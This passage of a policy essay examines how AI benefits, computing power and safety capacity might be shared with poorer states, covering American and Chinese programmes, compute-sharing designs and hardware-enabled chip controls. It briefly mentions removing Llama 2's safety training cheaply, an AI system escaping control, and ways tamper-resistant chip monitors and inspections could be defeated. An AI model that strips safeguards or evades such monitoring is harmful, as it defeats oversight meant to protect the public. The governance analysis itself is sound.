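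Most of this is not benefit sharing, which has to go beyond what the market would provide. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Cheap public finance could go beyond what the market would provide. The Export-Import Bank, the American government's export lender, launched ExportAI in May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A loan to Zambia on better than commercial terms would be a form of sharing, though Zambia would still have to repay it.

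The programme's conditions apply mainly to the sellers. No member of a group may be located in China or under Chinese ownership or control. Officials presume that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States. Applicants must also name a target market and describe the foreign competition there.

According to Mondaq, a proposal has a stronger case when demand is clear and American involvement could decide whether the buyer chooses American or Chinese technology. By this standard, a country gets more attention if it can pay and China is seeking its business. A very poor country that interests no Chinese company gets low priority, whatever its needs. Such a country would benefit from inviting a Chinese bid, just as a state outside an AI race might start a programme in order to be paid to stop it.

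### China's training places and open models

China presents its offer as help with development. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China would help countries of the "Global South" build their own capacity. He promised 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, centres for applying AI with six regional groups including the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*).

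The training comes to about 1,000 places a year. If they went only to the 37 other states that have signed up to China's new AI organisation, each would get about 27. That is enough to train some useful officials, but not to create an AI industry. Xi gave no budget or opening date for the centres and did not offer any chips. The weather system is the easiest promise to check, since anyone can count how many of the 30 countries are using it and see whether people get warnings in time.

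The new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has its headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists eight more countries that joined soon afterwards. Brazil, Kenya, Malaysia and South Africa are members, but India and the large Western economies are not.

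WAICO will have a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. Its priorities are training and joint research, matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it, and supporting the UN's work. The matching service resembles the American menu, because Chinese companies will presumably be among the main suppliers. SESEC reports that any state may join. That is a much looser condition than the Diffusion Rule's security standards, but members don't yet know what they will get.

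EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China became the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve the agreement, and that WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational. Russia followed. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, although it gives the same date for Russia's own decree. Either way, WAICO existed mainly as a signed text for its first four months.

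Chinese companies have delivered far more than the government's programmes by publishing the weights of their models for anyone to download. The startup Moonshot AI announced one such model, the very large Kimi K3, during the Shanghai conference. A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if China later objects to its foreign policy, but it cannot count on getting the next version. Running the largest models also requires many expensive chips, which most users in poor countries will have to rent.

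The supply of open models may also shrink. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China says that companies have more need to charge for their models as training costs rise, and that powerful models are becoming more dangerous to release. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to them. Xi's speech still supported open models, which suggests that any limits will not come immediately.

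### Promises from New Delhi and the UN

India hosted an AI summit in February 2026 that ended with the New Delhi Declaration. *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026), an editorial in the Emirati newspaper The National, reports that 86 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China. The declaration has seven themes and is based on the premise that people everywhere should share in AI, instead of a few countries and companies keeping it to themselves.

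Both frontier AI states could sign the declaration because it did not oblige either of them to pay for anything or hand anything over. Washington could regard its exports as a way of spreading AI widely, and Beijing could say the same of its open models. As in 1974, the governments agreed on wording that postponed decisions about the amount, the deadline and who would pay. Officials can quote the text in future negotiations, but signing it is weak evidence of willingness to share.

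The declaration provided no equipment, but the summit did produce a joint supercomputer project in India. The National reports that the project brings together an Emirati company and university, an Indian government research centre and the American chip company Cerebras, and presents it as infrastructure that lets nations govern their own technological future. The Emirati and Indian partners will have more control over it than over a rented system, but they still depend on an American supplier for the chips.

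The UN has the widest membership but the least money. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a New York University brief (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), describes the Dialogue as a two-day meeting where governments, companies and researchers exchange ideas without negotiating. The UN planned the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for May 2027. It gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so the work depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff.

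The UN meeting on AI governance cannot negotiate, so it cannot promise anyone chips or training. It can give poorer states a hearing, which matters because 118 countries had no part in the main earlier international initiatives on AI governance. The UN panel could also help them judge suppliers' claims. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, yet it endorsed the New Delhi declaration the same month. Its views on AI probably did not change in the two weeks between, so it seems to have found a general statement of principle easier to accept than a standing body it did not control.

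Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to lead to a negotiated plan, with an annex on shared computing power, data and regional training centres, and perhaps a voluntary trust fund to pay for it. At the New Delhi summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a larger fund, a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to build basic capacity in developing countries.

The $3 billion Guterres proposed is more than two-thirds of what the ozone fund had approved by the end of 2025, after 35 years. But his proposal relied on donations rather than agreed contributions, so governments could decline to give without breaking a promise. It also had no measure of success as clear as the ozone fund's, which counts kilograms of chemicals phased out, so governments that did give might not know what their money had achieved.

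### One order or two blocs?

On paper, the American and Chinese initiatives look like two blocs. The American programme excludes Chinese companies by design and favours markets where the United States and China compete. Washington also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supplies of minerals, chips and AI equipment, and in August 2026 the State Department began a programme to speed up trade in such goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Schaefer sees WAICO as China's deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way of moving poorer countries onto Chinese technology.

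Most countries are behaving as if they did not have to choose between the United States and China. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, but it also belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, two of the groups with which China plans AI centres. Mongolia's former president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said in Shanghai that his country was ready to develop AI "through cooperation with other countries, including China" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). Even the two rivals still trade, since China may apply to buy American H200 chips.

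WAICO's members have not had to leave any other body, and there is hardly a set of AI rules yet for them to abandon, so joining does not amount to defection. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This does not suggest that he saw it as a threat to the UN.

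The choice of five countries in the American rule of November 2026 fits the official explanation, the risk of smuggling, better than it fits punishment for joining WAICO. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are WAICO members, but Singapore and Thailand are not, and Singapore was among the first to sign up to Pax Silica. Kenya and South Africa joined WAICO and are not on the list. The rule could still divide countries, because an Indonesian company that waits months for a licence has a reason to consider Huawei.

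Blocs may form through technical choices more than through treaties. If a health ministry stores records in a format that works with one supplier's models, trains staff to use those models and bases its safety rules on that supplier's tests, it has joined one side without a vote in parliament. SESEC asks whether WAICO's openness will produce real variety or lead countries to adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. The American requirement that most packages cover everything from chips to applications raises the same question.

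### Does rivalry help poorer states?

During the Cold War, some poorer states benefited from competition between suppliers. In the 1950s the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain each helped India build a large steelworks, and India joined neither alliance. Similarly, a country with an AI offer from Washington can ask Beijing for a better one.

The same competition did not always help international order. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, partly because Egypt had bought arms from the Soviet side. Egypt then nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain, France and Israel invaded, which brought the great powers into open confrontation. After the war, the Soviet Union helped finance the dam.

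Joanna Wiaterek and Jan Pieter Snoeij, writing in Tech Policy Press, compare sharing AI with giving foreign aid, since states compete for influence through both, and think sharing AI may affect the world order more. Middle powers such as Sweden or Canada give a good deal of aid, but they can supply much less advanced AI, so a country that dislikes both leading suppliers has few alternatives. Wiaterek and Snoeij look to countries with bargaining power, such as India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market and might demand the means to build advanced AI locally as well as access to finished systems. They ask whether India could use its position to win better terms for other countries, though it might just as well use it for itself.

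The argument that these offers create dependence draws on *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the *panopticon effect*) or cut others off from it (the *chokepoint effect*). Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that carries messages between banks. American officials used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist finance after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions that Washington had pressed for.

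Large data centres and the companies that run the best models are hubs of this kind. A government that uses a foreign AI system could reveal its budget plans or negotiating position through the questions it asks, and the restrictions on Claude in June 2026 showed a hub being used as a chokepoint. Farrell and Newman also expected states that felt exposed to look for ways around the hubs. China did so after the United States restricted its access to chips. The restrictions therefore helped create a second supplier that poorer countries can bargain with, which weakens American leverage.

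Whether a poorer state gains or loses may depend mostly on when it bargains. Suppose foreign AI is worth 10 a year to a country, and two suppliers would each provide it in return for concessions worth 2, such as money, data or diplomatic support. Before it chooses, the country can bargain with both, concede 2 and keep 8. Once it has built its public services around one supplier, switching would cost 5. That supplier can then demand concessions worth almost 7 in the next year without making it worthwhile to switch, so the country may be left with little more than 3.

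This suggests that poorer states have the most bargaining power now, while most of them have signed little more than declarations. They could use it to get contracts that limit later changes, or they could run some services on each side's systems. Using downloaded models also makes it cheaper to leave. These precautions all require money or skilled staff, which Brazil has and Togo mostly lacks.

In the Mail & Guardian, the columnist Imran Khalid argues that software without control over hardware creates a "dependency trap", and that developing countries should pool their money in regional clouds. Pooling would give small countries more bargaining power as customers. It would reduce their dependence on foreign data centres more than on foreign governments, because a shared cloud in Africa would still use chips from companies in the same two countries, or from manufacturers that follow American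 export rules.

### What Washington and Beijing discuss alone

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The talks include no other states, and the next exchange was due by November.

Talks between the United States and China may be better for preventing a race or a dangerous accident than talks among all 193 UN members. The two governments host most of the companies that could cause the worst harm, and they can speak more frankly in private. The Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise became possible once Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In DigiChina's collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group names safety as one of the rare subjects on which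 the United States and China may be starting to want the same thing.

Poorer states could gain from such an agreement even if they had no part in making it, because an AI system that escapes control in California or Shanghai could damage banks and power grids in Lagos. But they might also fear a repeat of the nuclear treaty. The two leading powers largely wrote its text, and other states have complained about its unequal obligations for more than fifty years. If Washington and Beijing decide together which AI systems are too dangerous to share, other states may accept the judgement more readily after seeing the evidence for it. The UN panel could supply some of that evidence, but only if the two governments let it see what their companies know.

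Better relations between the United States and China could also weaken poorer states' bargaining power. Washington created its program of AI export offers largely to compete with China, and might put less effort into it if the competition eased. A safety agreement might also lead China to stop companies from publishing their most capable models, possibly for good reasons. Poorer countries would then be somewhat safer, but they would lose the one form of advanced AI they can now get for free and keep.

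## Would sharing computing power do what its advocates expect?

Free models are of little use without chips to run them, so many plans for sharing AI start with compute. A country can use it to run somebody else's model, adapt one to a local language or train its own. The leading states can also control access to chips more easily than knowledge of how AI works.

### Who has the chips?

In 2025 Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the AI industry, estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Its data covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, so the true shares could differ a good deal.

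T20 South Africa (2025), part of a network of think tanks that advises the G20 group of large economies, measures the gap by counting data centres. Nearly 90 per cent of the world's data centres are in G20 countries, and within the G20 the richer members have at least six times as many as the poorer ones. This probably understates the gap in AI, because a hall of ordinary web servers counts the same as a site with half a million AI chips. UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* gives a figure closer to what developers experience, the share of Africa's AI specialists who have the compute they need for their work.

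*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes two ways to change the distribution of computing power. Governments can make it harder for particular countries to get compute, as American export rules do, or they can help particular countries get more. A government with the power to restrict access has something to offer the countries it helps.

### Five designs

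The options that Dennis and colleagues describe differ mainly in what the recipient ends up with. A donor could subsidise chips. Several countries could share one computing centre, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN. A donor could also provide credits for cloud computing, or pay for access to finished models that their owners run. Chip makers might also build limits on use into the hardware, although this would need much more research.

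| Design | What the recipient needs first | What the giver can stop | What the recipient keeps after a quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised chips | Power, buildings and engineers | Repairs and future deliveries | The chips, until they wear out |
| Shared regional centre | Fast connections and cooperative neighbours | Depends on who runs it | Access, if the host country agrees |
| Cloud credits | Internet access and developers | Any job, at any time | Skills, and whatever it has copied out |
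| Access to finished models | Internet access and trained users | Any request, at any time | Skills |
| Chips with built-in limits | Power, buildings and engineers | Whatever the limits cover | The chips, unless someone can disable them |

Regional centres have attracted the most institutional planning. ITS Rio's *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power* proposes a body modelled on Gavi, the vaccine alliance, with richer and poorer governments, companies, researchers and civil society all helping to run it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a workshop summary, suggests starting with India's public supercomputers, which could be used to provide computing credits to partner countries, host models in many languages and train government teams.

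Gavi is a mixed precedent because it also helped run COVAX, which struggled when vaccines were scarce and rich countries bought them first. Advanced chips are scarce too, so an alliance that buys them on the open market could end up waiting behind the same rich customers. Unlike vaccines, chips also need electricity and maintenance for years after they are bought.

The Oxford initiative addressed the G20's part in this in September 2026 with *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20*. The G20 is an attractive forum because its members host most data centres and include India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa as well as both frontier AI states. T20 Brasil argues that an agreement there could set fair rules for compute and make decisions about AI less one-sided. But the G20 works by consensus, and the United States boycotted its 2025 summit in Johannesburg, so a binding promise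 to share chips would be hard to get.

### What would one per cent buy?

The largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt of electricity. An advanced chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so a one-gigawatt site could hold about 500,000 chips. If the owner gave one per cent of them to Malawi, that would be 5,000 chips, drawing 10 megawatts.

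If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the 5,000 would do about 4 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Malawi could therefore train a model with about twice as much computing as GPT-4, and with today's methods the model should be considerably better. The data centre that gave up the chips could do the same work in less than a day.

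The chips would be more useful for running models that already exist. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word) and was in use half the time, together they would produce about 430 billion tokens a day. That is about 20,000 for each of Malawi's roughly 21 million people, enough for several long conversations. AI agents that work on software for hours need far more. If each agent used 2 million tokens a day, the same chips could support only about 216,000 agents.

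So a gift of this size could supply a national service without bringing Malawi anywhere near the frontier. It would be benefit sharing, not power sharing, and the giver would lose very little. Dennis and colleagues worry that moving chips away from leading developers could delay discoveries that would have helped everyone, but losing 1 per cent of one site would hardly be noticeable.

Providing 5,000 chips would still cost more than governments have usually offered. At the industry's rough figure of $50 billion a gigawatt, the chips, with their buildings and equipment, would cost about $500 million. The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which the US government announced in 2024, promised $100 million for training and access across the developing world, which would pay for about 1,000 chips at that rate.

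### Would anyone use them?

Malawi's power stations have a total capacity of roughly 500 megawatts, and most of its people have no electricity at home. A 10-megawatt data centre running day and night would use about 2 per cent of that capacity. A government might reasonably prefer to spend the money on power lines, which would help people whether or not they used AI.

Internet access is another limit. Dennis and colleagues report that 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and cite a study of the region that found access at 47 per cent in towns but only 12 per cent in the countryside. Trained people may also leave. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that the obstacles go well beyond access, and that an organisation set up to spread the benefits would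 also need to build schools, infrastructure and local businesses. It leaves open whether this would be an effective way to promote development.

Donating expensive equipment is a poor way to share computing power if few people use it. In the Malawi example, each chip and its supporting infrastructure cost about $100,000. Spread over five years of constant use, that comes to about $2.30 an hour, plus perhaps 20 cents for electricity. If the chips are busy only a fifth of the time, each useful hour costs more than $11, and the ministry would probably have done better to rent. Cloud credits avoid this problem because the donor pays only for what people use.

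India offers an example of delivery under better conditions. Under a programme the government approved in 2024, private companies supply the chips and the state pays up to 40 per cent of the price for approved startups, researchers and public bodies. Officials have advertised an average rate of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The programme aims to provide more than 38,000 chips, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, a record of a discussion in February 2026. One startup, Sarvam AI, received access to about 4,000 chips to build models for Indian languages.

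India's programme is serious, although it comes to about one chip for every 38,000 Indians. India also had advantages Malawi lacks, including a large software industry and companies that already ran data centres. The headline figure is the number of chips on offer, not the hours people use them, and speakers in the same discussion warned that public computing centres can end up expensive and little used.

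India's programme provides little evidence about international order because the Indian government is paying for it. No foreign state gave India the chips, so none could ask for anything in return, although the US government still decides which American chips India may import.

### Would the market do it anyway?

Sharing compute would be redundant if poorer countries were about to get most of AI's benefits without help. Dennis and colleagues take this objection seriously. By the start of 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using the leading models was falling quickly. Since then, Chinese companies have published much stronger models, including Kimi K3 in July 2026, and most people will never need to train a model to benefit from one.

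But even a low price can be hard to afford in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues priced a moderate month's use of one leading model, a million tokens in and a million out, at $18 in early 2025. That was 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. A lower price per token won't help if people need many more tokens. If the price fell by 90 per cent but a clinic paying $18 a month began using agents that consumed twenty times as many tokens, its bill would double to $36.

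Supply can also stop, as the restrictions on Claude in June 2026 showed. Open models are less vulnerable to such restrictions, but they still trail the best closed models, and companies may release fewer of them.

The redundancy objection is therefore strongest when a donor pays for things people could soon buy themselves, such as chatbot subscriptions in Nairobi, and weakest for electricity, rural internet access and models in languages with few paying customers. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and applications for development, partly because these are useful whatever happens to AI and carry little risk.

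Cheap and plentiful AI would also weaken the political case for sharing, because a government has no reason to accept inspections in return for something its citizens can download for free. A powerful state can create a reason by first restricting the technology and then offering exemptions, which Dennis and colleagues count among the ways benefit sharing could become coercion. The recipient would then have to accept inspections to regain access it already had.

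### Access in return for restraint

Some proposals make the exchange explicit. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that a group of states, led by the United States and its democratic allies, make three commitments. They would regulate their own most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems (especially with states that would otherwise miss out), and use export controls and other tools to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

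Each commitment is meant to support the others. Regulation is a burden, so members need compensation. That compensation would be worth little if an outsider could ignore the rules and buy the same chips, so the plan also needs export controls. O'Keefe points out that the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, so they could harm a state by excluding it. Members would write the agreed standards into their own laws, and inspectors, other members and intelligence agencies would check that they complied. A state that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and software.

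O'Keefe wants recipients to help shape the offer from the start. They could choose from subsidised access to models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. He also warns that a state that received chips and a copy of an advanced model could leave the agreement and keep both. He says the benefits must therefore be useful to recipients but "robust to their defection", though he gives no design that achieves this.

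Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a stricter "Secure Chips Agreement" for the chips themselves, under which states would need an internationally certified system for regulating frontier AI before they could import advanced chips. Belfield also describes two ways to give access to a powerful model that allied governments and companies had built together. Users abroad could connect to the model directly, or the partnership could give a copy to a licensed organisation in each member state, which would serve local users. Inspectors would monitor the licence holders to stop them from copying the model or training it to do dangerous things.

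A licensed local copy of the model would give some protection against a sudden cut-off, because it is harder for the provider to switch off a machine in São Paulo than to refuse a request from it. Local copies would also give thieves more places to steal the model from.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more openly strategic proposal in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested that a coalition of democracies should secure a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by denying its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer AI's benefits to a growing number of countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually its isolated rivals would see that they were better off if they stopped competing and accepted the benefits too. Like O'Keefe, he compared the offer to Atoms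 for Peace.

O'Keefe asks recipients to follow safety rules, which any kind of government might accept, and leaves open whether non-democracies could join, whereas Amodei asks recipients to take a side. Amodei's plan could produce a large and loyal coalition, but it would stabilise the whole order only if China eventually accepted the terms. This poses a severe commitment problem, because China would have to give up its own means of pressure and trust a militarily superior coalition to keep sharing afterwards. China would have strong reason to keep building its own chips and recruiting its own recipients instead.

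Both proposals date from 2024 and rely on a lead in chips that is hard to get around. O'Keefe acknowledged that a Chinese supply chain independent of American technology would weaken the arrangement. His plan also works best if private companies do most of the advanced work and governments regulate them in good faith, because a government may be much more lenient towards a system its own armed forces want.

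### Cooperation or resentment?

ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation that works on technology and conflict, argues that no binding agreement on extreme AI risks will win broad support unless it also offers access. This is plausible because most governments have no frontier developers to regulate, so a treaty of restrictions alone would require them to help police a technology that mainly enriches other people. But access may not keep them in the agreement once they have it.

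Countries' demands may change as their AI sectors grow. According to T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries* (2025), most poorer countries begin with donor-supported cloud computing, often hosted abroad, then call for their own infrastructure, citing cost, control over data and the freedom to innovate. If so, cloud credits could succeed as development aid and still leave the recipient less willing to accept the donor's terms than before.

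Some donors hope that sharing AI will reduce poorer countries' demand for frontier computing of their own. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends partly for this reason that the United States help countries get useful AI applications (CNAS 2025). An American and a Kenyan official could agree to start such a programme even if the American hoped it would lead Kenya to stop asking for a national data centre and the Kenyan hoped it would help Kenya afford one soon.

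There is little evidence that sharing compute has changed how any state behaves. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) claims that AI is achieving what decades of diplomacy could not, noting that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. But both countries are rich and already had close ties with Washington, and each dealt with the United States rather than with the other. A better test would be whether they behave differently in their next dispute.

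Resentment is easier to predict when countries can lose access. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared AI and then loses it could be more vulnerable than if it had never had it. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) ask the G7 group of rich democracies for enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to chips, data, models and platforms.

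A supplier could guarantee access by promising two years' notice before ending a service, or by placing a copy of the model with a neutral party that would release it if the service stopped without cause. Like gradual cuts in aid, either guarantee would weaken the threat of withdrawal, which O'Keefe's plan relies on for enforcement. Allowing sudden cut-offs only for serious breaches, such as building a weapon, might preserve most of the deterrent while protecting a country that had only voted against the supplier at the United Nations. Someone other than the supplier would have to decide whether a serious breach had occurred.

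### Recipients who matter and the risks they bring

Malawi's 5,000 chips would probably not improve relations between the great powers. A very poor state's actions on AI matter in narrower ways, for example if smugglers use its companies to buy chips for someone else. India, Brazil, Indonesia and the Gulf states have more influence. CNAS names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as key partners for the United States, and both have money and energy. Countries that share computing power for strategic reasons therefore tend to share it with countries that could have paid for it themselves.

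Influential recipients could also become competitors at the frontier. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that middle powers pool talent and computing to build advanced AI together. It says they can still afford to train frontier models if they act jointly, but that the chance is disappearing. If AI leaders share too little, these countries have more reason to build their own systems, but generous sharing of the inputs may let them do so sooner.

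Any safety agreement would be harder to keep if more states could build dangerous AI systems. Suppose each of these states has a 95 per cent chance of obeying the agreement in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is about 90 per cent with two states and about 60 per cent with ten. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* raises the same concern about spreading compute to many states. Competition could also weaken safety within each country if developers cut their testing short to keep up with more competitors.

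Misuse is a different danger and does not need frontier-scale computing. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Anyone can rent the chips to do this to an open model, so refusing Malawi a public data centre would not prevent it. But the data centre's 5,000 chips could run many copies of such a model at once, for fraud or attacks on computer networks. A government could also use the chips to watch its own citizens.

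A supplier of cloud computing can reduce these risks by checking what its customers are doing, and the owner of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests. Both measures require the supplier to keep the power to monitor and refuse use. A supplier that can stop a terrorist from designing a pathogen can also stop a health ministry from using a model after its government has annoyed the supplier. It is therefore hard to make sharing safe for the supplier while also freeing the recipient from dependence. Adan and colleagues name preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities, transferring technology and redistributing money as the three pillars of their framework, but a recipient would experience the first as a limit on the other two.

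### Who holds the switch?

Built-in limits on chips are meant to ease this conflict by restricting a few dangerous uses and leaving the rest alone. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips that come with a second, much smaller processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The small processor can produce a report of the AI chip's activity that outsiders can check, or block work that breaks the agreed rules. Trying to open the case disables the device. A country could run its hospitals on such chips on its own soil, while other states could be confident that it was not secretly training a dangerous model.

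Dennis and colleagues note the obvious objection that a recipient would get access only by accepting outside control, when self-determination was meant to be one of the benefits. The recipient also has to trust that the chip contains no hidden controls beyond the agreed rules. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American company Nvidia to answer questions about possible backdoors in its H20 chip, after members of the US Congress had proposed making exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. That bill had not passed, and a working switch controlled by Washington would arouse much more suspicion.

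Aarne and Petrie reply that rival states could design and oversee the controls together, justifying every choice to one another, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. If they trusted each other too little to do this, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors' outputs matched. A country outside both blocs could then trust the chip as long as the blocs did not collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest duplicating the parts might raise the cost of the security measures from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the chip's price, which would be tolerable.

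Inspectors would also take random chips from the production line and disassemble them. If they tested one in every thousand, someone who tampered with 100 chips would have about a 10 per cent chance of being caught, compared with 63 per cent for 1,000 chips and 99 per cent for 5,000. Small violations would therefore often go undetected, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a thief might need to defeat just one device to steal a model from it.

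Joint control could make a recipient safer or more exposed, depending on the voting rules. Suppose three parties hold keys to the chips, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance in any year of wanting to cut off a particular country.

| Rule for cutting a country off | Chance in a given year |
|---|---|
| One supplier decides alone | 10% |
| Any one of the three can do it | 27% |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% |
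| All three must agree | 0.1% |

If the chips need regular permission from all three parties to keep working, the country is in the 27 per cent row, much worse off than with a single supplier. The country is safest if the chips keep working until all three agree to stop them, but then one friendly key holder could protect a government that really was building a weapon. Requiring two of the three to agree looks like a sensible compromise, although the figures assume that the parties decide separately, and two allies with keys might act together.

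The choice of key holders matters as much as the rule. If they were the United States, China and the European Union, Kenya would be protected against any one of them but would have no say of its own. The ozone fund requires each decision to win a majority among donors and a majority among recipients, and this rule could be adapted to chips. The United States has shown no sign of wanting to share control of its most valuable export in this way, and it has little need to as long as it can sell chips without doing so.

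A narrow rule would be easier for everyone to accept. ICT4Peace would leave countries free to set their own policies on data, content, industry and the use of AI, and reserve binding international limits for extreme risks. For example, the chips could block only unlicensed training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. Malawi's 5,000 chips would need about six years to reach that limit, so it would barely restrict Malawi. India's 38,000 would need about two years even if they were all Nvidia H100s working as one machine, but with a few times as many chips India would reach the limit within months. As training methods improve, models below the limit will also become dangerous, so it will have to be lowered, and whoever had the authority to do that would be deciding what India was allowed to build.

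## Would sharing safety capacity do better?

A frontier AI state has less to fear from sharing safety capacity than from sharing chips. A government can use chips to compete with the state that supplied them, whereas learning to test AI systems, or to repair the software its banks depend on, mostly helps it protect itself.

The most basic thing to share is the ability to test an AI system before a ministry or hospital relies on it. A richer state can publish its methods, lend staff to a new testing institute or train the institute's own staff. States can also report incidents to one another, so that police in Nairobi hear about a new kind of AI fraud in Manila before it reaches them. They can help one another secure data centres against anyone trying to copy a model or hijack the chips. They can share tools that find flaws in software so that its owners can fix them. A developer can also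 give defenders early access to a powerful model, so that they can fix the flaws it finds before attackers can use it.

Most of this costs far less than computing power. 5,000 chips and their buildings would cost $500 million, which could instead pay 200 specialists $100,000 a year for 25 years.

### Why the giver gains too

Countries use much of the same software, so an attack that starts in one place often spreads to others. In 2017 WannaCry, a malicious program that the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, reached about 150 countries within days and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. With better defences abroad, such attacks have fewer places to start and spread.

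Suppose an incident would cost the giver 100, and a safety programme costing 10 would cut the chance of it from 30 per cent to 15 per cent. The giver would save 15 on average, for a net gain of 5, even if the recipient still voted against it at the United Nations. Gifts of compute bring the giver no comparable return unless the recipient's policy changes. Sharing safety capacity also raises weaker fears about relative gains, since a well-defended bank in Kenya does not threaten the United States.

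But leading states use flaws in foreign software to spy, and they lose that access when others fix the flaws. WannaCry spread through a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for its own use until someone stole its tools. A government that values this intelligence may give advice freely but be slow to disclose particular flaws.

### Locks for an enemy's bombs

The closest historical parallel is nuclear safety. An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion anywhere could start a war that harmed everyone, so the United States had good reason to give every other nuclear power its best safety devices. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) examines why it shared some of them but withheld others.

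The best-known device is the *permissive action link*, a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s, knowing the idea gave another country most of what it needed to build its own. A Soviet engineer who learned that American weapons had coded locks could design a different lock for Soviet weapons without either side discussing how its bombs worked. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Pentagon official John McNaughton described the locks in a public speech.

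Later locks were much harder to share because designers built them deep into the weapon. Explaining one could reveal how the warhead worked or help an enemy defeat the lock. Written instructions were not enough, since much of the knowledge was *tacit*, meaning that people learn it by working beside someone who already has it. The scientists had to decide during a conversation what they could safely say, which required them to know and trust one another.

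Ding compares four cases:

| Recipient | Period | Type of technology | Technical contact with the United States | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Simple | Slight | Shared it |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Too limited | Withheld it |
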